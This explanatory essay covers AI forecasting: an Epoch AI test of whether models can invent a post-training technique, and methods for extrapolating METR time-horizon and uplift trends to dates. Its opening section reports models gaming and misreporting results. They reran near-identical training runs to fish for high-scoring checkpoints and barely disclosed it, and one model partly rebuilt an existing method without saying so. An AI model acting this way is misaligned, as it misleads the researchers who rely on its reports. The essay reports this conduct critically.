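*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could carry out a whole research project. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper.

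On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the share fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes produce a higher score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A researcher who has to check for this loses some of the time that AI saves.

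Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so testing them could no longer show whether they would have invented the method. They still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still obstacles.

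These results don't contradict METR's. If researchers choose the ideas while AI writes the code and runs the experiments, a company could double its pace with models that would fail Epoch AI's test. But the results are evidence against treating that doubling as a sign that AI is close to replacing the researchers. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic's best unreleased models, which Epoch AI didn't test.

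The comparison is also a hard one because Epoch AI chose a technique that it already knew had worked, and most human research projects don't produce anything as good. It plans to repeat the test with other techniques. Giving several human teams the same instructions and 3,000 hours would show how often people succeed.

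## Extending a trend to a date

A forecaster can extend a trend in any of these measures to a date by choosing the level it has to reach. The arithmetic is easy, and most disagreement is about the choices that go into it. Suppose the forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do software tasks that take a person a working month.

1. Choose a measure. This example uses METR's 50% time horizon.
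2. Choose the models. Only those with the longest horizon at their release count here, because small, cheap models would pull the trend down.
3. Choose a period and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. The slope gives the doubling time.
4. Set the level that stands for the milestone. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year.
5. Calculate the date with the formula below.
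6. Change one choice at a time and calculate the date again.

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working month is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. For an 80% success rate, the count has to start from the model's 80% horizon, which was only about 71 minutes. A working month is 7.1 doublings from there.

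| Doubling time | Working month at 50% success | Working month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original trend, from 2019) | 27 months: April 2028 | 50 months: April 2030 |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023) | 16 months: June 2027 | 31 months: August 2028 |
| 3.6 months (METR's November 2026 update) | 14 months: March 2027 | 26 months: March 2028 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the fastest rate and almost two years at the slowest. The true delay is probably shorter, because METR expects noise in the human times to make 80% horizons too short and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long, which exaggerates the gap between them.

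The forecast also depends on the starting point. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, starting from 5.3 hours moves the forecast from June 2027 to November 2027, and starting from 66 hours moves it to July 2026. Later evidence makes the July date very unlikely, because GPT-6 Astra could manage only about a work week in September 2026, according to Faisal. Starting from the fitted line is safer than starting from the latest record. If horizons had doubled every 4.3 months from Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, the longest in February would have been about 7 hours, and the forecast would be September 2027.

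Newer data reduce the uncertainty because they leave less of the trend to extrapolate. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, a horizon of one working month is only 2.1 doublings away. The three doubling times then give dates of April, May and November 2027, a spread of seven months instead of thirteen. However, METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two starting points aren't strictly comparable.

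### The horizon an automated coder would need

A time horizon of one working month is a convenient threshold, but few people care about it for its own sake. Many want to know when AI could replace all the programmers at an AI company, and nobody has measured what time horizon that would require.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that the Automated Coder would require an 80% horizon of one work-year, down from his earlier estimate of three. Starting from Opus 4.6's 71 minutes, one work-year is 10.7 doublings away and three are 12.3. The AI Futures Project reports that he put the current doubling time at four months, so the lower requirement brought the date forward by about six months, to September 2029 if the doubling time stays constant. His median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, more than a year earlier, because the group's model also allows growth to speed up.

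The case for a much lower requirement is that long projects can be split up. Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence that several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on the one before, but they can share a month-long project. One person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds its inventory page, and people almost always divide projects that take years of work in a similar way. If nearly all software projects can be divided like this, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, with some AIs assigning the pieces and others doing them.

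Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that no list of tasks captures. Dividing a six-month project into tasks that workers could do without that understanding might itself take two months. But AI is cheap and patient, so it could write far more documentation and keep far better records than a human team would.

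Anyone who doubts that METR's tasks resemble real work has reason to set a high horizon requirement. Naam found that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI. If that ratio holds, an automated coder that needs a one-month horizon on real work needs a horizon of almost three years on METR's tasks. Getting from one month to almost three years takes five more doublings, which adds 22 months at 4.3 months per doubling. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) consider it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. An AI might complete clearly defined tasks of any length and still be unable to work out what a vague request means.

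The group prefers to extrapolate coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't speed programmers up, so their simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

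Raising the required uplift from 20 to the 32 used in the group's full model delays the date by only four months. The estimate of current uplift matters much more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the lower of the two estimates from METR's second trial with software developers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04 pushes the date back almost two years, to April 2030. So the uplift method replaces uncertainty about the milestone with uncertainty about current uplift, which better experiments could reduce now.

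Three methods, based on horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak confirmation because the same people chose the inputs to all three.

### Constant, faster or slower

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a specific date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because progress showed no sign of slowing, and until it does, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

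Since that comparison, the doubling time has fallen from 7 months to around 4. This could be a single step up to a faster rate or the start of continuous acceleration, but the difference hardly matters for a nearby milestone. The table starts from Opus 4.6 and assumes the first doubling takes 4.3 months.

| Time for each further doubling | Working month at 50% success | Working year at 80% success |
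|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter than the one before | April 2027 | July 2028 |
| Constant | June 2027 | December 2029 |
| 10% longer than the one before | August 2027 | June 2032 |

The shape of the curve changes the projected date of the first milestone by four months and that of the second by four years. In the top row, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit before September 2029. An infinite horizon would mean only that the length of a task no longer limited what AI could do.

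Progress may accelerate because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this feedback into three links: more capable AI does more research work, more research work produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, he thought the first link was much stronger than he had before. He was less sure about the second, because research also needs computing power for experiments. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in computing power contradicts economists who expected a shortage of computing power to hold up progress immediately, but the shortage could still matter later. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, which companies can't train without more chips.

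Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He calls himself less bullish about continued acceleration than the AI Futures Project. Even without it, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

Forecasters can easily count AI's help twice. A doubling time of 3.6 months already reflects whatever help AI gave researchers while they built the latest models, so it would be a mistake to halve it because AI has doubled the speed of research. Only further increases in that help should shorten the doubling time.

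Time horizons could also start growing faster with no change in the pace of AI research. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested that the best measure of a task's difficulty is how long it would take a large team, rather than one person. The two times are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, because a team can't speed those up much, but a team can finish longer tasks much faster than one person. Suppose a team would need 40 hours for a project that takes one person 100 hours, and 80 hours for a project that takes one person 1,000. If an AI's horizon doubled from 20 to 40 to 80 hours of team time, its horizon in one person's time would grow fivefold and then tenfold. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may have had a similar effect on the horizons of earlier models.

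Slower growth is just as easy to justify, because companies can't multiply their spending on chips every year for long. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI made up the difference. Some of the recent speed may also have come from expanding reinforcement learning, which is easiest while it uses a small share of a company's computing power.

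This is why careful forecasts have a long tail of late dates. In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030, and a 90% chance by October 2070. If AI doesn't reach the milestone while computing power is growing quickly, each later year brings less progress. A member of the AI Futures Project warns that disappointing results could therefore shift probability into that tail, making the group less certain of the date.

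### Models that the public can't see

METR's chart includes only public models, and it omits some of them. In May 2026 it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A trend based on public models estimates when a capability will become publicly available, which may be months after it first exists.

If companies always held their models back for the same length of time, the public trend would give the right doubling time, but every date extrapolated from it would be late by the length of the delay. A changing delay is worse because it also distorts the doubling time. Suppose public horizons double every 4.3 months, and a company's best internal model goes from two months ahead of that trend to five months ahead within a year. The company's internal models have made 15 months' worth of progress in 12, so their horizon has doubled every 3.4 months. A company that stopped releasing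 its best models for safety reasons could make the public trend look flat while its internal progress continued.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a rare source of scores for both public and unreleased models. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same models. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. Because this small gap is between versions of the same model, it doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic's newest unreleased model was. Leaving out the unreleased models would have made Anthropic's recent speed-up look somewhat smaller.

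### Dates from November 2026

Five days after METR published that assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI, which could do essentially all white-collar work, at 35% to 65% before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. The group used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher:

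| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend what staff say about how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
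| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they are conservative in that respect. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several draw on what Anthropic and its staff have reported about their own work, and Davidson's model assumes that software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating.

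The February date needs the most caution. Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's report that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the fastest of their forecasts. They kept the same model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7 figure. This is the correct way to update if the model was right and something unlikely happened. But if the model was wrong, the remaining runs may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons, and they are a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Also requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gives a later date.

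METR's report influenced the new dates more than any other source, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of its evidence. METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think any errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

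Naam's objections point to much later dates. He thinks forecasters should extend the trend in real work instead of the one on benchmarks. In OpenAI's data on its researchers' tasks, the 80% horizon calculated earlier was 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubled about every 19 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month in 2041. But the 50% horizon from the same data was over two hours and doubled every five months, so it would reach a working month in May 2029.

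The dates for two success rates on the same tasks differ by twelve years, which is a sign that one of the trends is unreliable. It is probably the slower one, which would change completely if the measured success rates shifted by a few percentage points. The 2029 date is better supported. It is about two years later than the date from METR's tasks, partly because work that takes an OpenAI researcher a month may take a newcomer several. A simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, which *Progress Report* (2026) lists among METR's work from last winter, put the near-complete automation of AI research around 2032, but it predates most of the evidence of acceleration.

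### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra published a forecast for METR's tasks on January 14, 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a 50% horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below 40. The faster trend alone implied about 41 hours. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. METR then had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reported that the model had solved 14 of them at least once, and four of those reliably. By March she expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

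Astra's work week in September was already near the upper end of her January range. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would be about 85 hours at the end of December, so her March forecast may turn out slightly too high. However, these measurements are too uncertain to meaningfully distinguish 85 hours from 100.

METR's own staff did no better. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the best published horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, twelve of them gave an average 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Passing 32 hours would have required a doubling about every 3.8 months, which is close to what happened. The respondents were only about 60% confident that METR would still be able to report a comparable number. They were right to doubt this, since METR had to replace many of its tasks, and a strict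 judge might not count Astra's result.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought that 2025 might bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he described progress as probably somewhat faster than before but not much faster, and called AGI before 2029 "substantially less likely". The shortfall that moved his forecast didn't last long, because Opus 4.6 passed eight hours within six months, on METR's central estimate. Still, Greenblatt's description fitted the data he had, and it is too early to score his forecast about 2029.

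Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Most members of a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025 expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which seemed on track. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, were further off than AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

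Todd identifies two mistakes in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was a similar compromise. Todd also thought of progress in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark is a doubling, so it is better evidence of a coming rise from 10% to 20% than of one from 10% to 12%.

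A forecast between two trends is reasonable when nobody knows which will continue, but it can hide how different the two outcomes would be. If the horizon will be either 18 or 41 hours, a median of 24 describes neither case well. A forecaster could give both numbers and a probability for each. Readers could then see early in the year which was coming true.

Fitting a trend carefully doesn't prevent surprises either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must do without first writing out its reasoning. The researchers had used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra reached roughly 30 minutes in September 2026.

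The least accurate forecast came from people who weren't extending a measured trend. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He had assumed that finding new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

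Some forecasts were about right, and others were too fast. For the end of 2025, the median forecast in Epoch AI's survey was 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The survey was also about right on RE-Bench but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Most forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment so far. The scenario in *AI 2027* was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then 75%, and by August 2026 the group's range was 70% to 90%.

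That last comparison offers another way to calculate a date, by stretching a whole scenario instead of one trend. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 80%, it would run from 26 to 41 months, or mid-2027 to September 2028. The method assumes that everything is delayed by the same proportion, including events that have no precedent.

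Most of these misses come from the same two years and happened largely because growth sped up and stayed fast. They are closer to one mistake that many people made than to a dozen separate ones, so they don't show that forecasters are always too cautious or justify bringing every date forward. The same forecasters would be too early if growth returned to its old rate. On Astra's figures, that slowdown would delay a one-month horizon by only about seven months, but it would delay a one-year horizon at 80% success by years.
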